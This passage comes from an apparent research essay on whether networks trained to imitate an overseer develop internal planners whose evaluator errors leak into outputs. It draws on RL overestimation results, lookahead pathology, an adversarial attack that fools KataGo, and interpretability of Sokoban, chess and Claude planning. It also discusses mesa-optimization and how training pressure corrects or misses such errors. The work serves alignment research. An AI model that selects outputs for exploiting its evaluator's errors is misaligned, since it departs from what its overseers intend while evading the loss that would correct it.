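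They also counted how often a planner found a working plan in some round but ended with one that failed. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 0 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In six of the combinations the figure was at most 8 per cent. This count somewhat overstates the damage, because it includes a problem even if only one earlier plan happened to work, so the fall from 56 to 39 per cent is better evidence.

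Tian and colleagues found that, among plans for problems that the search had already solved, predicted cost barely distinguished failures from successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 for the two-room task and 0.55 for the cube task. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on the two-room task but not on the cube task, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the world model mispredicted.

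### Evaluators that learn alongside the search

In the experiments so far, the evaluator finished learning before the search began. In some reinforcement learning experiments, both learn together. The evaluator is often a *Q-network*, which estimates how much reward will follow if an agent takes a given action in a given situation.

An ordinary policy network outputs an action in one pass. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to revise its action before settling on it. The network makes a first guess, receives the gradient that shows which small changes would raise the estimated value, and outputs an improved guess. It revises the guess five times for each action. This is a local search like those in the previous section, except that the network has also learned how to take the steps. It is perhaps the closest example to a planning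 subroutine inside an imitator among systems whose search and evaluator researchers can observe.

They compared the Q-networks' estimates with the rewards that followed in the simulator, starting from 100 randomly chosen situations and actions. With the standard settings, the policy that searched led to larger overestimates than the ordinary one. Those settings already included some protection. The system trained two Q-networks and used the lower of their estimates, which for two networks equals their average minus one standard deviation:

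estimate = μ − βσ, with β = 1.

Raising β to 2.5 reduced the overestimation. With β at 2.5 on most tasks and 1.5 on one, the searching policy matched or beat the ordinary policy on every task. The ordinary policy kept β = 1 because a higher value had not helped it. So the result doesn't show that search would have done as well without the more cautious evaluator.

Marino and colleagues also found that slightly better actions hardly mattered when they tested the finished agent. Finding them was useful during training, when it led the agent to try actions with high estimates. If the agent tries an overrated action, it receives the real reward, and training can then lower the estimate.

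This correction works less well in a family of planners called TD-MPC. These planners simulate short sequences of actions with a learned model, add a learned estimate of the final state's value, and carry out the first action of the best-scoring sequence. A separate policy network suggests actions and is also used in the value estimate. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates for its policy network with the rewards the network earned over 100 episodes. The estimate was 15 per cent too high for a hopping robot with 4 action dimensions and 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, it was 746 per cent too high on a sliding task and 2,159 per cent too high on running.

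These figures concern the policy network's behaviour, so they don't measure how much the planner overrates the plan it selects. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to the difference between the policy network's behaviour and the planner's. The planner collects the training data, so the data contains few of the actions the policy network would take, and overestimates of those actions can go uncorrected.

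They illustrate this with a small network of states with two possible endings, one of which is overrated. From one starting point, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds the good ending, so it never visits the overrated one and the error remains. From another starting point, the same error leads the planner to the worse ending. When Lin and colleagues trained the policy network to stay closer to the planner's actions, average reward more than doubled on the humanoid tasks but rose only slightly on a second set of high-dimensional tasks.

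Looking further ahead can in principle make a planner less dependent on the value estimate at the end. Lin and colleagues prove that planning H steps ahead multiplies this dependence by at most γ^(H−1), where γ is the weight given to reward one step later. But with γ = 0.99 and three steps, the guaranteed reduction is only 2 per cent.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) found that a learned evaluator can also underestimate. When TD-MPC2 was used to estimate the value of a stronger agent's episodes, its estimates were far too low if it had trained without a planner, and much closer, though still low, if it had trained with one. The likely reason is that the planner samples many random actions, so the evaluator learns about situations it would otherwise not have seen. Planning during training can therefore improve an evaluator, and whether an evaluator is too optimistic depends partly on whose behaviour it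 is estimating.

Some newer systems distil the planner into the policy network, which creates another way for errors to persist. The planner chooses actions again for stored situations, and the policy network learns to copy its choices. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent never carries out these new choices, so no reward arrives to correct them. When the paper's system produces the choices to copy, it averages estimates across several learned models and planning depths and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It reached its predecessor's final performance with 57 per cent fewer simulator steps. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a planner with a similar penalty, based on how much several value networks disagree.

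### Why deeper search helps in chess and Go

Board games provide the best evidence that searching with an imperfect evaluator can help. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other, and the versions that looked further ahead won most of the games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the same network without any lookahead reached 3,055.

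These programs have an advantage over most planners because they usually know the rules exactly. A chess program can't mispredict where a knight will land, so a line of play can't score well by relying on an impossible move, as the plan through the wall did. Its only errors are in judging the positions where the lookahead stops.

Some lines of play also reach the end of the game, where the program can replace its estimate with the true result, and deeper search reaches more of these endings. A program that uses a reward model to choose among a thousand written answers has only the model's estimates to compare.

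*Monte Carlo tree search*, the method used by the Go program AlphaGo Zero, also averages. It scores a move by the mean of its estimates for the positions it has examined after that move. If it has examined 100 positions and overrates one by 50 points, the move's score rises by half a point. A search that took the highest of the 100 estimates could add the full 50. Monte Carlo tree search also spends more time on moves that look good, which gives it a chance to find the reply that refutes an overrated move.

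Averaging evaluations reduces error only if the errors differ between positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, largely by getting it to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The positions in these lines of play share this error, so their average contains it too. Giving KataGo more search made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

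In some games, deeper search also makes decisions worse even when no opponent exploits the program. Dana Nau and Donald Beal discovered this independently around 1980, and researchers call it *lookahead pathology*. Suppose every position in a game offers two moves, and the player to move can win if at least one of them leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose also that the final results are independent and 61.8 per cent are wins for the player to move, which keeps the proportion the same at every level of the tree. Finally, suppose the evaluator misjudges 5 per cent of positions at random, at any depth.

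A program that applies this evaluator directly to the current position is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If it looks two moves ahead and works backwards, the error rate is about 7 per cent, rising to 11 per cent with four moves and 15 per cent with six. The errors grow because a position is lost only if both moves lead to wins for the opponent, so a mistake about either move makes a lost position look won.

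The pathology is usually less of a problem in real games, where neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is far ahead after one move is probably ahead after most of the others, so one mistake matters less. Nau showed that the pathology disappears in an artificial game where a position's value builds up gradually along the path that leads to it. Judea Pearl argued that early endings, such as a blunder that loses at once, can also prevent it because they give the search exact results.

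But the pathology does occur in real games. In *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that deeper search sometimes chose worse moves in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. In their simulations, the pathology was more common when positions had many possible moves, when the evaluator could give only a few different scores, and when neighbouring positions had less similar values.

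### From visible planners to internal ones

A planner inside the network that imitates the dispatcher would have few of a chess program's advantages. It would have to learn how long each road takes to drive, and it couldn't test a route before answering. It might average over many estimates, but only if training happened to produce that kind of search. In mathematics or programming, a network might be able to check some of its steps exactly, which would make its situation more like a chess program's.

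An internal search may also be much smaller than those in these experiments, because a network with a fixed number of layers can run only a limited number of improvement steps before each output. The two-room plans got worse only after 11 rounds with 300 candidates each. But Marino and colleagues saw extra overestimation with five steps, so a small search can still favour results that its evaluator overrates.

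The main difference is in training. When exact search returned an empty translation, the translation model did not change. If an internal search selects a bad route for a training question, the imitator's answer differs from the dispatcher's and the imitation loss goes up. Training can then correct the evaluator, stop the proposer from generating that route, or teach the rest of the network to replace it. The reinforcement-learning systems also get feedback on what their searches choose, but from rewards rather than an overseer's answers.

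Feedback of either kind corrects an error only if the error affects something that training checks. Suppose the dispatcher's imitator still estimates that the pass road takes 50 minutes instead of 75, but every village near the pass in the training data also has a valley road that takes 40. The search always picks the valley road, as the dispatcher does, so the error never adds to the imitation loss. The search first wrongly picks the pass road when the firm starts delivering to a village whose valley road takes 60 minutes.

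## Do trained networks search internally, and what do they select for?

A plan inside a network exists only as *activations*, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. To read them, researchers train *probes*, small models that predict some fact from the activations, such as where a chess piece will move two turns from now. A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not be using it. So researchers also change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

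Leakage requires a network to hold several candidate plans, score them, and choose among them by score; storing one plan is not enough. Researchers have come closest to finding all three steps in a network that plays Sokoban.

### How a network plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The most studied Sokoban-playing network is *recurrent*, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations forward. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Its 1.29 million parameters make it tiny by current standards.

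The network's developers trained it by reward rather than imitation and gave it no instruction to plan. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network of this design. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, the routes became more accurate, so the network was still updating its plan during the wait.

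Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as leading along that route. Depending on the layer edited, the network chose the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels where the choice was about the player's own path, and in 56 to 81 per cent of those where it was about a box's path. Edits to the activations of similar size but in random directions worked in at most 34 per cent of levels.

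Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of the 96 channels, the numbers describe paths. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box will move right from that square. A chain of these squares makes a path. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

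When a level begins, the network marks squares near the boxes and the targets. Small arrays of weights, called *kernels*, then extend these marks into paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than the ones that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Negative activations at walls and targets stop a path from going further.

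If a path reaches a dead end, the negative activation at the wall spreads back along the path through the same kernels and weakens it, so an alternative can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by making the negative activation at the wall positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route through the wall.

Surviving paths compete because the channels for different directions subtract from one another at each square, so a direction with a small lead soon suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

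To see how much the network relies on these channels, they erased what the channels had accumulated over earlier steps and kept only what the network could recompute from the previous picture of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

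The rest of the network, D in the notation of the first section, does little besides read out the plan, so a bad plan would usually become a bad move. One set of channels picks out the next move from the path, and another copies that move across the board for the final layers. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the player's action about 99 per cent of the time by editing either set.

### What the strongest path is strongest at

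Researchers who worked on the same network have disagreed about whether this counts as search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They found that it revises its plan, but they found no evidence that it holds several at once, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The 2025 analysis, which looked at the weights as well as the activations, found that the network does hold rival paths at the same time, and identified the connections through which one suppresses the other.

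The work still didn't find a separate score. The number that marks a square as part of a path also determines whether that path survives, so the network proposes and evaluates paths in the same operation. This may be why the earlier probe found nothing. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides about the work by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls the mechanism "sort of a value function" and presents the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. Whether that label fits depends on how explicitly a network has to represent its objective. A path's strength does decide between options, but it is hard to point to anything in the network that represents "good plan" apart from the plan itself.

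Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path channels don't record a path's length, even though training penalized the network for every step. The network still usually chooses short paths, because paths grow by one square at a time and the first to connect a box to a target suppresses the others.

They tested this on a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. They edited the starting activations so that each route was already drawn in except for its last two squares. Both routes then reached the target, and the network chose the longer one, which had a higher activation on arrival because it approached in a straight line. When they left three squares missing on the long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short one.

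In this experiment, a worse plan beat a better one because it had a higher score, as happens with an evaluator error. But producing this result required editing the starting state. In ordinary play, plans that finish first also tend to be short, and the network's selection criterion performs about as well as the one that training rewarded.

The network's *value head* estimates future reward. Training uses such estimates to identify moves that turned out better than expected. The value head reads the last layer's activations and sends nothing back, so it doesn't choose between paths. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would give a rough estimate of how many steps remain. If so, the network estimates the length of its plan only after choosing it.

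None of the network's real failures that have been explained come from an overrated plan. On boards much larger than those in training, the network fails to complete good plans because activations fade as a path gets longer, and the two ends never meet. The network could solve a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25.

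Some other failures happen because the network acts too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six extra steps of thinking at the start raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Success dropped slightly when they allowed more than 16 extra steps. This drop would be expected if longer search led the network to plans that it overrated, but nobody has traced the drop to that. The network could also get worse because training never ran it for so long without moving.

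The network's unexplained choices may be the best place to look for overrated plans. According to the 2025 analysis, moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. A faulty score is one of several possible causes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value head, which predicts who will win. The value head learns from the results of games. During training, the engine searches from each position, and the policy head learns to match the share of the search's visits that each move received. The policy head therefore imitates a slow search guided by a Leela network. This resembles distillation from an amplified overseer, with a search program in place of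 the human.

Researchers can also run the network without the search program, so it must choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead during that pass. The researchers used puzzles with one clearly best line of play and left out those that are easy to solve without considering later moves.

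The network keeps a set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed one piece, ran the network again, and copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's following move, two turns ahead, would land, even though the network only had to output the current move. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square where the current move lands. A simple probe could read off the move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

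Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, although how it looks ahead varies a great deal from position to position. The network therefore probably has several candidates, but neither analysis identified a score for each line or a step that picks the line with the highest score. The network might instead recognise a promising line from its pattern, and that recognition might directly strengthen the first move.

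The most informative result for leakage comes from "forgotten puzzles", where an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found them by applying the policy head to the activations of earlier layers, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

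Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten positions. In one, the network could force checkmate in two moves but gave the right first move a probability of only 5.8 per cent. When Sandmann and colleagues cut a single connection that carries information back from the later move, the probability fell to 1.0 per cent. So look-ahead supported the right move, but something else outweighed it.

A preference for cautious play seems to cause the forgetting. The forgotten moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87 per cent of the puzzles involved giving up material. In 68 per cent of them, the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best such adjustment led the network to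 solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

They also ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the overseer would have done. On average, the search put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, so the network was departing from its overseer rather than inheriting an error. The error arose after the look-ahead, which already favoured the right move, so correcting the look-ahead's scores, if it has any, would not have helped. In the dispatcher's firm, the equivalent would be an imitator whose search finds the valley road but whose later layers replace it with a worse route.

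The same later layers usually help. When Sandmann and colleagues had versions of the network play each other, a policy taken from the second-to-last layer had an Elo rating of 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the full network. Positions like the forgotten puzzles probably never came up in training, so the imitation loss could not correct the override. Later layers that can discard a good plan can presumably also discard a bad one, and they are more likely to misjudge either kind of plan in unfamiliar positions.

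The evidence does not establish that the value head serves as the missing evaluator. If one plays each move and gives the network the resulting position, the value head rates the right move above the chosen one in 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This takes a separate pass through the network for each position. It shows that the network can evaluate these positions when given them as input, but not that it evaluates future positions the same way when choosing a move. The external search program does run the value head on resulting positions, and with enough search the engine recovers the forgotten puzzles.

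### Planned words in a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which is imitation, and then usually train it further with some kind of reward. A planner inside the model could come from either stage.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model started the second line, its activations contained "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end it. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the second line began, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

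So the model had more than one candidate, and its choice shaped the words that came before the rhyme. It is less clear why the model chose "rabbit". The word fits both the rhyme and the carrot, and these associations could have activated it more strongly without any part of the model comparing two possible lines. As in Sokoban, the activation that represents a candidate may also be its only score. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the explanations in Lindsey's work apply only to the prompts analysed, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

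Later layers can override earlier ones in language models too. Sandmann and colleagues cite Halawi and others (2024), who found correct answers in the middle layers that disappeared from the output when the prompt contained false examples, and Wang and others (2026), who found something similar when a model deferred to its user. Neither case involves a plan, but both suggest that a language model's D does more than pass on what earlier layers have computed. The Sokoban network, where D adds little, may therefore be the exception.

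A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and it may generate options, assess them and change course in text that a developer can read. This counts here as search outside the network. It doesn't show whether the model also compares candidates within a single forward pass, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether current AI agents internally optimize for a goal.

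### The case for expecting internal search

According to the compactness argument from the first section, a general method for finding paths can take less space than a record of the paths. In a town with 1,000 road junctions, a table that gives the next turn for every pair of start and destination needs about a million entries. A map might need 3,000, plus a method for finding routes on it. Closing a road changes one entry on the map but may change thousands in the table. The map and the method should therefore fit more easily than the table into a network that has limited room and is trained on varied problems.

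The Sokoban network behaves roughly as this argument predicts. It applies the same few kernels at every square, so it doesn't need separate weights for a path in the top left corner and one in the bottom right. It also solves some levels larger than those it was trained on, whereas a record of memorised solutions would solve none. Training used 10 by 10 grids with four boxes, and the network's final layers only accept that size. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards.

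The connections through which paths suppress each other were in place after about 19 million steps of play, less than 1 per cent of training. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

These networks all learned from rewards. Krueger argued that a network trained instead to imitate a planner's decisions will tend to become an approximate planner. Leela is some evidence for this, because its policy head learned to match the choices of a search and the network came to look ahead. But the policy head shares its layers with the value head, so learning to predict who wins could also have produced the look-ahead.

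### The case against

Scoring thirty candidates in a search takes about thirty times as much computation as scoring one, and the network has to fit all of it into a fixed number of layers. A rule of thumb that is right 95 per cent of the time may reduce the loss more than a search that needs the same layers.

The Sokoban network shows how tight this budget is. At the start of a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step carries a 0.1-point penalty but gives the network another three runs through its layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that forcing six steps of thinking at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles, and that networks trained with an option to wait at a smaller penalty used it in place of many of the circles. Reward training made the delay worthwhile, but an imitator has no such option unless the overseer also paused,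 because the imitation loss would otherwise count the extra steps as mistakes.

Networks can also combine many heuristics to solve problems that seem to require an algorithm. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and others (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic this way. Sokoban also suits a planner unusually well, because its rules are exact, what happens on a square depends only on its neighbours, and the network's grids match the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

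Another objection is that "search" is ambiguous. Some researchers use it for any general procedure that takes a problem and returns a good solution, while others reserve it for procedures that list possible actions and evaluate the consequences of each. Standard path-finding programs may evaluate millions of options, but people working on a hard problem seldom consider more than a few dozen. They break the problem into parts, look for analogies, and often arrive at an answer without comparing it with alternatives.

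The compactness argument supports search in the broad sense, because it gives a reason to expect general methods. But a general method need not compare many candidates, and leakage depends on that comparison. If errors are normally distributed, as in the section on statistics, an evaluator overrates the winner of 100 candidates about three times as much as the winner of three. A network that plans as people do, by comparing only a few candidates, could therefore plan well with little internal selection.

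Current evidence supports the expectation that training can produce internal plans, at least where a task rewards looking ahead. There is much less support for the expectation that it produces a proposer and a separate evaluator, as in the dispatcher's imitator. The two are merged in the Sokoban network, where researchers understand the mechanism best. Evaluator errors are still possible there, since a path's strength may not match its quality, but they are harder to isolate because changing a path's score also changes the path.

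### Has anyone shown leakage from an internal planner?

This work neither shows nor was designed to show that a planning subroutine's objective leaks into a network's outputs. To show this, researchers would have to find an imitator that departs from its overseer's behavior because its internal search overrated the option it selected.

The Sokoban network's mechanism is close to the one in question, but the network learned from rewards and has no overseer whose answers its outputs could depart from. The best solution to a level could stand in for the overseer's answer. Even then, researchers have seen the network choose a worse plan because that plan had higher activation only in a case where they drew most of both routes themselves.

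Leela's policy head is an imitator, and Sandmann and colleagues could compare it directly with its overseer. But nobody has found an evaluator inside it, and in the failures they traced, look-ahead produced the right answer. In Claude, researchers have found candidate rhymes but no evaluator. Since there is no single right rhyme, there is also no standard for judging whether the chosen candidate was overrated.

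## What does training to match an overseer do to a planner's errors?

When a planner's mistake raises the imitation loss on a training question, the training program computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight in the network. It computes this backwards from the output, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Training can correct an evaluator error only if the gradient reaches the evaluator and is large enough to change its weights meaningfully.

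The account below of where the gradient goes is deduced from calculus, not measured. Networks with a visible selection step provide some ways to check it.

### Where can training repair a wrong route?

In the earlier village example, the dispatcher chose the 60-minute valley road, but the imitator sends the van over the pass. That route takes 75 minutes, though the evaluator estimates it at 50.

Training can change the evaluator so that it gives the pass a worse score than the valley road. If the evaluator improves by learning that steep roads are slow, its estimates for other mountain roads improve too. Training can instead stop the proposer from generating the pass road for this village. The 50-minute estimate then stays in the network and does harm again if the proposer generates the pass for a different village. Training can also teach D to replace the pass with the valley road. If D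 learns this as a rule about loaded vans in January, the mistake may return in July.

All of these repairs can lower the loss on the training question by the same amount, so the loss does not favour the one that works best on other questions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training selects a model by its outputs, not by its internal objective. By contrast, they note, training a component directly to predict the objective favours accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would have led to good behaviour. The evaluator in the dispatcher's imitator is not trained this way, so a constant error in all its scores, for example, would go uncorrected because it never changes which option wins.

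One repair can also stop training from making the others. Once D always replaces the pass with the valley road, the answer is right whatever the evaluator estimates, so the gradient on that estimate falls to zero.

*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) describes a network that contains a tree search and learns from its final output. Learning which branches to explore was difficult because the gradient estimates for those choices were noisy. But the network performed reasonably well even when it explored branches at random, because the learned parts that combine and read out the search results made up for the poor exploration.

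In other planners, the gradient reaches the selection criterion easily. The planner in *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) encodes images of the current scene and the goal, then adjusts a plan in small steps to bring its predicted final state closer to the goal, so the distance to the goal serves as the evaluator. Its developers trained the planner on how well the finished plan matched an expert's actions, rather than on the distance itself, and passed the imitation loss back through every planning step. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019) explains that the system learns a distance for which this kind of planning produces the desired actions. Imitation alone can therefore shape an evaluator. But this planner improves a single plan by continuous adjustments, so the gradient never has to pass through a choice between separate candidates.

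### Why do losing candidates get little correction?

Suppose the search returns only the candidate with the highest score. If a route is estimated to be ten minutes slower than the best one, changing its estimate by a second doesn't change which route is returned or the training loss, so the gradient on its score is zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that comparisons such as "greater than" have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which prevents the gradient from passing through them.

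The winner's score has a zero gradient too, even when the winner is wrong, because a tiny change to the score wouldn't change which route wins. But the winning route still affects the answer, so the gradient can reach D and the proposer that generated the route. With perfectly hard selection, training would therefore repair errors by changing the proposer and D, and would leave the evaluator's mistake uncorrected.

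A softer selection gives each candidate j a weight that rises smoothly with its score:

w_j = exp(v_j / T) / Σ exp(v_i / T).

T controls the softness, and as it approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring route. Suppose the network outputs route j with probability w_j and the dispatcher chose the valley road. The loss is then −ln w_valley, and its gradient on the score of any other route j is w_j / T. Training lowers that score in proportion to the route's weight, even if the route does not score highest.

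For one village, the valley road takes 40 minutes and the pass takes 75. The evaluator again estimates the pass at 50 minutes, so the valley road scores highest despite the error.

| Softness T, in minutes | Probability of the pass when scored at 50 | Probability of the pass when scored at 75 | Loss removed by correcting the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 2.9% | 0.284 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.09% | 0.126 |
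| 2 | 0.7% | below 0.001% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0.00005 |
| Hard selection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soft selection creates training pressure to correct the pass's score even before the error changes which option wins, while hard selection creates none until the firm delivers to a village for which the pass scores highest.

A network need not select at random. It can instead pass on a blend of its candidates, b = Σ w_i c_i, where each c_i is the set of activations that represents a candidate. Changing the score v_j then changes the blend at the rate

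(w_j / T)(c_j − b).

For a losing candidate, w_j is close to zero. For a winner that has nearly all the weight, c_j is almost equal to b. A sharp blend therefore barely corrects any score, even when the wrong candidate has won. If two routes differ by ten minutes and everything after the blend stays the same, the correction is about 460 times weaker at T = 1 than at T = 5. It is also about four times weaker at T = 50 than at T = 5, where T = 50 gives both routes nearly equal weights. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) shows the same pattern in a simulated games console with adjustable softness, where the gradient was most informative at intermediate softness and faded to zero as the selection sharpened.

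Large language models often contain a visible selection step of this kind. In a *mixture-of-experts* layer, a router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and the layer uses only the highest scorers. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the formula above for the selected experts, with T = 1, and shows that the scores of unselected experts receive no gradient from that input. The analogy with a planner is imperfect because a planner generates new candidates for each question, while the router always chooses from the same set of experts.

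Routers do become sharp in practice. In an experiment in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), a router divided its weight among four experts. On average, it took 1.37 experts to cover 70 per cent of the weight after 8,000 training examples, and only 1.07 after 800,000. Each figure comes from a single training run. If internal planners follow the same pattern, training will correct their evaluators mostly while selection is still soft.

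Mixture-of-experts models can also leave rarely selected experts undertrained. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), these models tend to select the same few experts, so developers usually add a loss that spreads inputs across all of them. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes another option, the straight-through method, which ignores the selection when computing the gradient, so every expert's score gets a correction. Both methods require developers to know where the selection happens, which they would not know for a planner that emerged in training.

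Correcting the evaluator's estimates for winning candidates can also improve its estimates for losing ones. The evaluator uses the same weights for many roads, so learning that one steep road is slow may change its estimate for another. A route that loses for one village may also win for the next, where its estimate can be corrected directly. These effects will be weakest for roads that resemble none of the frequent winners.

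### How strong is the pressure?

An *exploiting answer* is one that the planner selects only because the evaluator overrates it. Suppose that on some question the imitator gives an exploiting answer probability m, that the overseer never gives this answer, and that the imitator otherwise matches the overseer. Every answer the overseer does give then has 1 − m times its proper probability. The extra loss on that question is

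−ln(1 − m).

The extra loss is about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) for m = 1 per cent, 0.69 for 50 per cent and 2.3 for 90 per cent. It grows without limit as m approaches 1, so training strongly penalizes confident exploitation on common questions.

Errors on rare questions, by contrast, add little to the average loss. If the imitator gives the exploiting answer with 90 per cent probability, but only on one question in a thousand, the average loss rises by just 0.0023 nats. Now suppose the dispatcher chooses between two equivalent city streets and takes the first one 60 per cent of the time, while the imitator gives each street a probability of 50 per cent. This adds 0.020 nats to the loss each time. If the choice comes up on one question in five, fixing this trivial mismatch lowers the average loss by nearly twice as much as eliminating the exploit.

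The pressure also weakens as training succeeds. In a simple model, one adjustable number z sets the rate m = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient of the extra loss with respect to z equals m. With small, steady training steps, m falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. Real training adjusts many shared weights and may be faster or slower.

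A small rate per answer can still matter if the imitator makes many decisions in a row. With a 1 per cent chance of an exploit at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The average loss per step rises by only 0.01 nats, although most sequences now contain an exploit. Over all 100 steps, the extra loss adds up to about 1 nat, which is −ln(0.37), where 0.37 is the probability that a sequence contains no exploit.

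None of these figures depends on how much damage the exploit does. A wrong road that makes the trip two minutes longer adds as much loss as an equally probable one that makes it two hours longer. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that earlier interactive imitation methods likewise neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions.

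### Why is a shared error not leakage?

For an inherited error, training pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose the dispatcher always takes the pass because of the old table, while the imitator's evaluator has the correct figure of 75 minutes. If the imitator gives the valley a probability of 90 per cent, its loss on the question is 2.3 nats, and training moves the evaluator's estimate towards the table's 50.

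An imitator that copies the dispatcher's error is therefore doing what training rewards, whereas a leaking error raises the loss.

The same evaluator error can produce leakage in one village and an inherited mistake in another. Suppose the table lists the pass at 65 minutes, the evaluator estimates 50, and the drive actually takes 75. If a village's valley road takes 60 minutes, the dispatcher picks the valley and the imitator picks the pass, which is leakage. If the valley road takes 70 minutes, both pick the pass, and the imitator has inherited the dispatcher's mistake. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the chosen routes, because the dispatcher and the evaluator can be wrong about the time by different amounts and still favor the same route.

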